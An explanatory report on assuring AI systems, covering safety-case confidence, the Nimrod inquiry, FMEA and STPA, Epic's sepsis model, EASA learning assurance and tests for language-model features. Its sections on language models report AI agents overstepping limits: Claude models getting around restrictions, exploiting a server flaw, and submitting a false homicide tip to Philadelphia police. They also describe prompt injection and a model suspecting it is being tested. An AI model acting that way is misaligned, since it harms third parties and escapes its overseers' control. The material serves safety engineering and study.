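Each piece of evidence leaves some doubt, and a reviewer has to judge how much remains about the top claim. A test result is strong evidence for a claim only when the result would be unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose a reviewer starts 50 percent confident that the X-ray model is good enough, and a good model has a 95 percent chance of passing the test. If a bad model has only a 5 percent chance of passing, a pass raises the reviewer's confidence to 95 percent. But if so many of the test X-rays show chest drains that a bad model would pass half the time, a pass raises it to only 66 percent.

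Doubts accumulate when a claim depends on several others. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a safety case for an advanced AI model in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. The developer claims that it can detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. This depends on seven components, and all of them must hold. If they are independent and equally certain, 95 percent confidence in the whole requires

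p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993.

The developer would have to be 99.3 percent sure of each component. Adding up the doubts about each component gives almost the same figure, and this cautious method does not require the components to be independent. Barrett and colleagues think such confidence would be extremely hard to achieve for any of the claims, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components.

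Calculating confidence this way usually makes a more thorough safety case, with more sub-claims, look weaker. Bloomfield and Rushby once proposed this method but no longer recommend it for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), they choose the calculation according to how the sub-claims are related. For example, if each sub-claim covers a different hazard, they average the confidence in the sub-claims, weighted by each hazard's share of the risk.

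When two independent pieces of evidence support the same claim, the combined doubt is the product of the doubts each leaves. Suppose engineers are 95 percent confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90 percent confident from analyzing the code without running it. The remaining doubt is 5 percent of 10 percent, or 0.5 percent, so their combined confidence is 99.5 percent. In *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) compare this reasoning to running several different versions of a program for greater reliability.

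The gain depends on whether the methods are independent. If the engineers are only 90 percent sure that the two methods are different enough, Bloomfield and Rushby's formula gives just under 90 percent confidence, which is less than testing alone gives. That seems too pessimistic, because the testing would still provide some evidence if the methods overlapped. But the engineers could no longer justify 99.5 percent confidence.

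Many weak pieces of evidence do not add up to strong evidence if they depend on the same assumption. Suppose the X-ray tool passes tests at ten hospitals, and each test alone would leave 20 percent doubt. If the tests were independent, the combined doubt would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But suppose all ten hospitals took their labels from old radiology reports, and there is a 10 percent chance that such reports systematically omit one type of urgent finding. If they do, none of the tests would support the claim, so the ten tests together cannot justify more than 90 percent confidence. Testing ten more hospitals in the same way would not help, but having radiologists recheck the labels at one hospital might. In Barrett and colleagues' example, the same team and budget may serve several of the safeguards, so one staff shortage could weaken them all.

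### The Nimrod and the risk of confirmation

On September 2, 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe aboard a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan, causing a fire and explosion that killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case was only about 18 months old. It had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000 but "missed the key dangers", according to the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

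In a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, described what had gone wrong. The manufacturers wrote the entire safety case, and very few of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40 percent of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled. The fire resulted from decades-old design flaws, but the safety case was the best opportunity to find the danger.

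Haddon-Cave's broader criticism was that people writing military safety cases set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking why it might not be. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in assurance. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for a system's safety but do little to make it safe.

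A hospital buying an X-ray tool could easily repeat these mistakes. The vendor would probably write much of the safety case because it has the training data and the technical knowledge, but it also wants to make the sale. It might cite a million X-rays without a reported injury, much as the Nimrod's supporters relied on 30 years of flying.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the organization that runs the equipment write them with its front-line staff. But people inside an organization may share its assumptions, so Barrett and colleagues also want outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws. The hospital could do both by having its radiologists help write the safety case and independent experts look for flaws in it. The experts would need access to the model and the test data. Otherwise they might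 check the process and not the substance, like the auditors Haddon-Cave criticized.

Recording doubts also helps, but only if someone has to act on them. Officials approved the Nimrod safety case despite its open risks. A hospital could prevent this by keeping the tool switched off until the safety case's authors have refuted each recorded doubt or a named manager has accepted it.

Safety cases also go out of date. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers link claims to indicators they monitor while the system is in use. For example, if a system for detecting people missed someone in five successive video frames, the developers would investigate the cause and look for gaps in the argument. For the X-ray tool, the trigger could be a monthly check in which the model flagged fewer than 90 percent of urgent cases. Such indicators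 can reveal that a claim is no longer true, but they may miss a hazard nobody thought of.

### Whether safety cases improve safety

There is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer than other methods would. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, call the evidence for the method's value "poor" and describe accounts of large projects that succeeded with it as "little more than detailed anecdotes". The main study of the method's effectiveness relied on interviews in which practitioners reported their own experience, and on published literature, little of which was systematic empirical work. Some critics think companies would do better to spend the money on following detailed, prescriptive standards for their industry.

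Better evidence about safety cases would be hard to get, because companies publish few of them and a controlled comparison could require a company to assure the same product twice. Most other safety activities lack this kind of evidence too, so its absence is not a reason to prefer them to safety cases.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suggest observing how engineers use safety cases in practice. Safety cases may work mainly by making engineers understand their own system better. If so, a company that had a language model write its safety case could lose most of the benefit.

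## Finding the ways an AI system can fail

The safety case for the X-ray tool included a sub-claim that the tool's requirements cover every important way it could harm a patient. Engineers support such a claim with failure analysis. They list the ways a system could fail and record each failure's cause, effect, severity and any safeguard that would catch it. For each failure, they then write a requirement to prevent or limit it and a test of whether the system meets that requirement. The standard ISO 14971 requires much of this for medical devices. Manufacturers must identify hazards, estimate the risks, choose and verify controls, and assess the risk that remains, according to *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026).

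### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team asks how each component of a system could fail and how that would affect the rest of the system. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what the hospital did and which drugs to continue. The components include the patient record, a program that selects parts of the record, the model, and a program that sends the letter once a hospital doctor has signed it. A few lines of the analysis might look like this.

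| Failure | Possible cause | Effect and severity | Safeguard | Requirement and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter omits a new blood thinner | The selection program skipped the pharmacy record | The patient stops taking it and has a stroke (severe) | A program compares the letter with the discharge prescription | Every prescribed drug appears with the right dose; test on past discharges, including long drug lists |
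| The letter mentions a follow-up visit that nobody booked | Most letters the model learned from mention one | The patient misses needed care (moderate to severe) | A program checks the booking system | Every visit matches a booking; test on patients who have none |
| The letter contains another patient's diagnosis | Someone pasted a note into the wrong record | The family doctor treats the wrong illness (severe) | The hospital doctor reads the draft | The program rejects notes with a different name or birth date; test by planting such notes |
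| No letter appears | The server is down | The letter arrives late (usually minor) | Staff write it by hand | Staff receive a warning within five minutes; test by disconnecting the server |

Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. If the omitted blood thinner scores 9, 3 and 8, its number is 216. The missing letter might score 3, 4 and 1, for a number of 12. These numbers help a team decide what to fix first, but a possibly fatal failure that scores 10, 2 and 3 can end up with the same number, 60, as a nuisance that scores 3, 5 and 4. For a new AI system the frequency score is often a guess, and Gangopadhyay and colleagues warn that a risk score without recorded assumptions may mislead reviewers.

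### Systems-theoretic process analysis

FMEA works best when harm begins with a component that breaks. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to cover accidents in which every component works as designed. The team starts from the harms it wants to avoid. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process, and what information each controller gets back. For every action in the diagram, the team asks whether harm could follow in any of four situations:

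- nobody takes the action when it is needed;
- someone or something takes it when it is dangerous;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

An action that could cause harm in one of these ways is called an unsafe control action. The team then looks for circumstances that could lead to it and writes a requirement to prevent it.

Suppose the hospital's program sends each letter as soon as the doctor signs it. Two hours later the laboratory reports that the patient's kidneys are too weak for the new drug. A team using FMEA could easily miss this problem because no component failed; the letter was accurate when the doctor signed it, and the laboratory was on time. An STPA team would ask whether "send the letter" could come too early. The team might then require every letter to list the tests still pending and name the person who will follow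 them up. Testers could check this requirement with cases where patients went home before their results arrived.

Harm from a medical device often depends on the user and the patient as well as the device. Gangopadhyay and colleagues give the example of an infusion pump, for which analysts must consider wrong dose entries, misleading alarms, time pressure and patients who are unusually sensitive to a drug.

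Both methods depend on what the team thinks to ask, so a team analyzing an AI system needs to know how such systems have failed before.

### Epic's sepsis alert

In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

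Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients and reported the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The test covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was only 0.63.

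The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, or 18 percent, but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67 percent of them. Only 843 of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, and the other 6,128 were false alarms. Doctors had already given many of the 843 patients antibiotics promptly. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received prompt antibiotics, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

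Epic had defined sepsis differently. As Singh explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the company counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated each case from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at about the time they recognized it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of American health authorities, and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not clinically meaningful. This was a failure of validation, like the one at the chemical reactor.

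Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, which roughly supports Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and it beat the first version at every site. False alarms remain common. With the alert threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the first version. According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organizations were still using the old one.

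The second version's measured performance also depends heavily on what researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when every prediction counts separately, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. A patient may receive a hundred scores during a stay, and counting by stay gives the model credit if any score before the onset of sepsis crosses the threshold, even one from days earlier. A nurse needs to know what the current alert means for the next few hours. Wong and colleagues looked only four hours ahead and found that staff would have had to follow up between 24 and 69 high scores to find one case.

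### Failures in predictive models

The sepsis models illustrate three of the failure types that machine learning adds. One is distribution shift, which occurs because the relationships a model learns from its development data can change with the patients, the equipment or local habits. At the four health systems, the AUC of Epic's first version ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Part of the difference may come from the mix of patients, since the share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department ranged from 39 to 72 percent. Even with local tuning, the second version's scores were not interchangeable between hospitals. The alert threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected. A suitable requirement is a minimum detection rate, tested on the hospital's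 own recent patients.

A model can also rely on cues that have nothing to do with the illness, because training strengthens any link between an input and the right answer. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a high score could reflect the doctor's suspicion more than the patient's condition. Wong and colleagues list this among the likely reasons for the model's poor results. Its AUC fell from at least 0.76 to 0.63 at Michigan, but this drop doesn't measure the effect exactly, because the definition of sepsis changed too. Wong and colleagues ran a cleaner test on the second version by counting only the scores from before a clinician acted, and its AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03.

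An average can hide a model's poor performance in a subgroup. Such performance often arises because the training data contain few people from that group or because the model has less information about them. At Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis cases met the criteria within an hour of the first evaluation, before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second version's scores for such patients because the scores vary too much, so the researchers excluded these cases. The model caught 60 percent of the remainder, or about 42 percent of all sepsis cases. Doctors may recognize many of the early cases unaided, but a hospital that expected the alert to catch 60 percent of all its sepsis cases would be wrong. Failure analysts should therefore ask which patients a test left out, as well as how the model performed for each age group, sex and race.

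### Failures in language models

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation, and a likely sentence can be false. Two of the commercial scribes that Fox and colleagues tested recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations, perhaps because notes of medical consultations usually describe one. Physicians in the Davis pilot found serious errors in about one draft in 20.

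Developers often reduce invention by having the model retrieve relevant documents and cite them. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) points out that the cited passage may not support the claim, in which case the citation makes the error more convincing. Testers should therefore compare each statement with the passage it cites. Omissions need a different test, because a letter that leaves out an allergy contains no statement about it to check. Testers have to decide from the patient's record what the letter should contain, then check that it does.

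A language model can also follow instructions hidden in its input. It receives both the user's request and the documents it should work on as text, and many systems do not reliably distinguish between the two. An outsider who can place text in a document may therefore be able to change what the system does. Kasneci and Kasneci cite a 2023 demonstration of this against real applications by Greshake and colleagues. The discharge-letter tool could receive such text in a referral from another clinic or an email copied into the record, and could then produce a false letter or leak personal data.

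A success rate for such attacks is less useful than a rate for accidental errors. If 1 in 1,000 known attacks works, an attacker who finds that one can use it every time. Kasneci and Kasneci therefore recommend that software outside the model control which actions the model may take. For the letter tool, this might mean requiring that no text in a patient's record can change where the letter goes.

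### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

An agent can do harm by taking an action that nobody authorized. It chooses its own steps toward a goal, and a step that helps complete the task may break a rule or fall into a gap between rules. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report of October 9, describes four kinds of such behavior by the company's Claude models:

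- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal and says it notified each agency.

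In one automated exercise, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved killing on a Philadelphia police website, which had a form for tips. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model filled in the form as if it were a possible witness and sent it. The tip mentioned "seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

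The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticized the company for taking two months to report the incident, though 81 days passed between the tip and the notification. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

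The list of prohibited actions was missing an entry, like an incomplete failure analysis. An STPA team would have taken "submit a form" as an action and asked when it could be dangerous. A rule allowing the model to read pages but not submit anything would have covered the false murder tip without anyone having to foresee it, although it would also have prevented some legitimate exercises.

Better rules alone would not have prevented most of the other cases. Anthropic attributes them largely to "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. A hospital that lets an agent order blood tests therefore has to plan both for gaps in the rules and for an agent that may not obey them.

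The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, 43 times on an exercise in retrieving protected data from a simulated network. In nine runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's general releases. The rate therefore cannot be applied to a hospital product, but it shows that unauthorized actions can be frequent when a capable model has the means to take them.

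### Failures that look normal

Staff notice when a server crashes, but nothing alerts them when a model returns a wrong answer in the right format. At Michigan, the screen showed no alert for a patient whose sepsis the model had missed, just as it showed none for a patient without sepsis. The researchers found the 1,709 missed cases only by comparing the model's scores with what later happened to the patients. The false tip likewise arrived through the website's ordinary form.

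Kasneci and Kasneci argue that such failures may be more dangerous than obvious ones, because organizations rarely adopt a system that looks broken, and routine success leads people to rely too much on a system. Their paper is a perspective piece with no measurements of its own, but the spread of Epic's first model to hundreds of hospitals fits their argument.

An analysis built around breakdowns is less reliable when failures are silent. A team may record that a component works whenever it returns an answer, even a wrong one. It may also estimate how often a failure occurs from incident reports, which include only the failures that someone noticed. If staff notice one in 20 drug omissions, five reports a year mean about 100 omissions. The team may also list a human reader as the safeguard, although readers often miss errors in fluent text.

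For each possible wrong output, the team should therefore ask how anyone would discover the error. The evidence has to come from a source other than the model, such as a later diagnosis, the discharge prescription or a second radiologist. If there is no such source, the team should give the failure the worst detection score, and how often it happens is unknown even after years of use without complaints.

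### Why no list of failures can be shown to be complete

A single example is enough to add a failure to the list, but collecting more examples cannot prove that the list is complete. Engineers can come close to proving this for a simple device in a controlled setting. The pressure valve, for instance, responds to a single number, so they can work through its whole range. They cannot do the same for a discharge-letter tool, because it may receive any text in a patient's record and the hospital around it keeps changing. Gangopadhyay and colleagues therefore aim to improve the coverage of hazards and make the remaining uncertainty visible, rather than prove that the list is complete.

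A rough estimate of what is missing is sometimes possible. Suppose two teams work separately, and one finds 40 failures and the other 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's failures. If it also found half of all the failures there are, the total is

N = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together the two teams have listed 50 failures, so about 10 remain. This estimate assumes that the teams are independent and that every failure is equally easy to find. In practice both teams find the obvious failures, which makes the overlap between their lists large and the estimate too low. The remaining failures are likely to be obscure.

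Language models can quickly add to a list of possible failures. But in a review of 90 papers on using them for safety engineering, Gangopadhyay and colleagues found that the models tended to miss rare hazards and repeat common ones. Two teams using similar models might miss the same failures, and their agreement would then be poor evidence that the list was nearly complete.

Searching records of past behavior has similar limits. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and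 used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is encouraging, but a search with only a 50% chance of catching each such incident would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic's scan also could not reveal failures that involved no internet access.

The list will always miss some failures, so the most valuable safeguards are those that respond to an effect whatever its cause. The program that compares each discharge letter with the prescription would catch a missing blood thinner whether the selection program skipped a page, the model dropped a line, or something happened that nobody on the team had imagined.

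## Checking the data and the trained model

Failure analysis produces requirements, such as the minimum share of urgent X-rays that a tool must flag. The developer then has to check both the data and the trained model to show that the model meets them. Aviation has the most fully specified process for these checks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described it in March 2024 in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team.

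One of EASA's example applications is a vision system that guides landings by using a camera to find the runway. A company developing such a system would go through seven steps.

| Step | Document or result |
|---|---|
| Define the operating conditions | A list of parameters, such as distance from the runway and height of the sun, with a range for each |
| Set data requirements | A statement of how accurate, traceable, complete and representative the images and labels must be |
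| Collect and check the data | Separate training, validation and test sets, with a report on gaps and errors |
| Train the model | A fixed model, with a record of its design, settings and training results |
| Verify the trained model | Results for accuracy, stability and performance in bad conditions |
| Verify the version that runs on the aircraft's computer | A comparison with the original model on the same test images |
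| Test it inside the whole system | A result for each requirement, using the real camera and connected equipment |

Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for the data and training and calls the result a W-shaped process.

### Rules still in draft

The concept paper is not binding. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. They turn the European Union's AI Act requirements into specifications for aviation, as EASA (2026) explains in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the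 Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving toward such requirements.

In June, EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment. It adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit knowledge) and highly automated systems that may operate with nobody present.

Industry is writing a companion standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, through a joint committee that the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International set up in 2019. In August 2025 the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026.

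The 2025 draft is the most detailed process available, but it covers only models that learn from labeled examples and stay fixed in use. It also does not yet cover aviation's two most critical design assurance levels, A (catastrophic failures) and B (hazardous failures), which apply to the functions whose failure is most likely to kill people. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not initially accept machine learning at those levels either.

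### Operating conditions and data

For the runway system, the operating conditions might include visibility, the height of the sun and blur from camera vibration. The model's limits can be narrower than the aircraft's. For example, a pilot may be allowed to land in fog but not to use the camera system while doing so. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a method for defining these conditions because EASA gives developers no further guidance. Some conditions are hard to define at all, and EASA concedes that nobody can codify every background that might appear in an image.

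A data set is complete if it covers all the operating conditions. One way to check is to divide each parameter's range into intervals and count the images in every combination. With ten parameters and five intervals each, there are about 9.8 million (5¹⁰) combinations, and most would contain no images. EASA expects developers to cover every pair of parameters when they check the trained model's performance. Ten parameters form 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 in all. A company can test that many, but it may miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a low sun, a wet runway and snow beside it.

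A data set is representative if conditions occur in it about as often as they do in use. For a single parameter such as time of day, a standard statistical test can compare the two distributions. But completeness often requires extra images of rare conditions, which makes the data less representative. Suppose the model detects the runway in 99 percent of clear images and 80 percent of hazy ones. It will score 89.5 percent on a test set in which half the images are hazy, but 98.6 percent in use if only 2 percent of landings are hazy. The company should report the results for each condition separately and weight them by how often pilots will meet that condition.

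The company must also look for errors in the labels and differences between the camera that collected the images and the one on the aircraft. EASA draws on a European research project, Machine Learning Application Approval, which found that judging completeness usually takes extensive work by experts. The counts can reveal gaps in the data for conditions the company listed, but not conditions it left out.

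### What a test score supports

EASA requires the company to show that it can reproduce the training process, and does not yet accept models that keep learning in use. Developers fit the model to the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions, and hold back the test set for the final check. For safety-related systems, no image in the test set may also appear in the other two. This rule still allows near-duplicates, such as two video frames taken a tenth of a second apart, so a stricter developer would keep whole flights, or whole airports, out of training.

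Repeated use makes a test set less trustworthy. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model on the same 500 images, and each version has a true success rate of 90 percent. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will score about 92.5 percent by luck. EASA therefore warns that a company may need a new test set if it changes the model after seeing the test results.

EASA also asks for a mathematical limit on how much worse the model could perform on new data than it did in development. A classic result in statistical learning theory gives a limit on this gap, G, that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

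G < √{[d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / N}

Here N is the number of training images and d, the VC dimension, measures how complex a pattern this type of model can fit. If both are one million, the limit is about 0.83. A model that made errors on 1 percent of its training images could then make errors on up to 84 percent of new ones. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would take more than 100 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

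A large test set gives a tighter limit on the true error rate, whatever the model's complexity. With 10,000 independent test images, the company can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is no more than about 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. That limit is still far too loose to show the very low failure rates that aviation requires.

Both limits assume that new images come from the same distribution as the old ones. An external test uses data from somewhere else to check whether the model still works when that assumption fails. For the runway system, that data could be images of airports in another country. Epic's sepsis model showed why such tests matter, although a test at one hospital is only weak evidence of how well a model will work at another.

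Subgroup results need confidence intervals because subgroups often contain few cases. Suppose the chest X-ray tool flags 470 of 500 urgent X-rays, or 94 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 92 to 96 percent. Of the 500, 20 came from portable machines, and the tool flags 19 of those. That is 95 percent, but the interval runs from 76 to 99 percent, so the hospital cannot claim that the tool meets a 90 percent requirement for portable X-rays. To support that claim at a measured rate of 94 percent, it would need a little over 200 urgent portable X-rays. A team that examines 20 subgroups should also expect about one of the 95 percent intervals to miss the true rate by chance.

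### Robustness tests and formal proofs

Testers next test the model on more difficult input. EASA distinguishes stability, which concerns small fluctuations such as sensor noise, from robustness in adverse conditions such as snow. Testers also use images from outside the operating conditions and images deliberately altered to mislead the model. These tests can find weaknesses, but a model that works in artificial fog may still fail in real fog.

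For small networks, software can sometimes check every input in a region instead of a sample. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this in *Reluplex* for 45 experimental networks designed for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network receives the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft and scores five instructions: four kinds of turn and "clear of conflict". Each of its 300 units either passes a value on or outputs zero, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. Within each combination, the network is a linear formula. Their program can rule out large groups of combinations without examining them one by one.

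One property covers situations where the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching head-on at high speed. The researchers proved that none of the 42 networks they tested for this property would ever choose "clear of conflict" in these situations. For another property, the program found an input that violated it, which is also useful because engineers can examine that case.

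The head-on proof covers a very small part of what the system must do. At the speeds involved, the aircraft would be less than a second from meeting. The proof does not show that the network chooses the right turn, that the sensors report the right distance, or that a series of instructions keeps the aircraft apart. The method also needs a precise definition of the inputs, which is possible for "straight ahead" because it is a range of angles, but no formula defines the set of all images that contain a runway. EASA calls formal methods promising but says that, in current research, they appear to be limited to local evaluations.

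### The installed version and the whole system

The model that runs on the aircraft may differ slightly from the one that developers test on a large computer. To fit the model on a smaller computer, engineers may store its weights with fewer digits or remove some weights. EASA wants the company to rerun the test set on the converted model and explain any differences. The company should compare the two models image by image, because the total score can stay the same even when the errors change. If conversion corrects 30 errors and creates 30 new ones, the score is unchanged, but the new errors may occur at more dangerous moments. Hardware can cause further complications, and EASA says that graphics processors, which developers often use for AI, will need their own guidance.

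The company then tests the model on the aircraft's computer, first with its supporting software and then with the real camera and other connected equipment. A delay between the camera and the display could put the runway marker in the wrong place even if the model handles every image correctly. Finally, the company checks that it has completed all the planned tests and that they cover the operating conditions.

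Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report, list similar evidence for fixed networks trained on labeled examples:

- the requirements, including safety limits and the operating environment;
- the choice of algorithm and the model's design, complexity and performance;
- performance during development, after training and after conversion;
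- the details of how engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft;
- how the converted model fits into its component and the larger system;
- verification and validation of all of these.

The NASA researchers call the list incomplete and do not specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality. EASA likewise leaves the company to define acceptable levels for many of its measurements. A regulator can use either document to spot missing evidence, but must still judge whether the company's thresholds are strict enough.

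The process has been tried in practice at least once in the United States. Collins Aerospace gave the FAA a description of the operating conditions, the training data and the test results for its small network that suggests cruising altitudes. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA then approved a document recording how such evidence could satisfy its requirements. This was an easy case, at the low criticality level D.

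### What changes for a language model

A hospital that wants a language model to draft discharge letters will usually buy one from a supplier. EASA's guidance for purchased models lets a company rely on the supplier's documents for part of the evidence about training, but the company must still run its own tests and prepare to deactivate functions it does not need. Suppliers of general-purpose language models rarely disclose their training data in enough detail, and a hospital cannot simply remove a model's ability to give legal advice. According to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), Issue 03 would allow such models only under strict limits on criticality.

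The tests also change, because many different letters could be correct for the same patient, whereas a runway is either in the marked place or not. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) recommends "golden sets", in which experts pair each test question with the facts an answer must contain. Software can then check for those facts without requiring particular wording, but it will still miss a false statement that nobody thought to prohibit.

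The same input can also produce different outputs. If the model omits an allergy from one patient's letter in 5 percent of runs, a single run will miss the omission 95 percent of the time. Testers would need 59 runs on that patient's record to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the omission at least once. Developers can reduce the variation by making the model always choose the most likely continuation, but small changes in the record may still change the letter.

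Thousands of letters are too many for doctors to grade, so developers often use another model. Suppose 2 percent of letters have a serious omission, and the grader catches 90 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of good letters. It will flag 6.7 percent of all letters, and almost three-quarters of its flags will be wrong. If doctors have measured the grader's error rates on a sample, the hospital can correct the result:

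true rate = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

The corrected rate depends heavily on how often the grader flags good letters. If it actually flags 6 percent of them, the same 6.7 percent implies a true rate of only about 0.8 percent. The doctors therefore need to check a large sample, and to repeat the check if anyone changes the grader or its instructions.

Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for these tests. A high score on medical exam questions is evidence that a model knows medicine, but the letter tool mainly has to find the right drugs in a long record and leave nothing out. The model may also have seen the benchmark's questions during training. Zhou wants tests that reflect the tasks the product will perform and the people it will serve.

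Even a realistic test provides weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) found that a pre-release Anthropic model usually considered that its alignment might be being tested.

### A test framework for language-model features

Zhou groups the risks of language-model features into six categories and assigns tests to each. The main example is an assistant that answers questions about how to use a clinical research platform.

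| Risk | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Check that an answer gives the correct time window for a patient's visit and agrees with the document it cites |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Ask for a diagnosis and check that the assistant refuses |
| Privacy and security | Plant fictitious patient details in the documents and try to make the assistant reveal them |
| Bias | Ask the same question about patients who differ only in age, sex or ethnicity |
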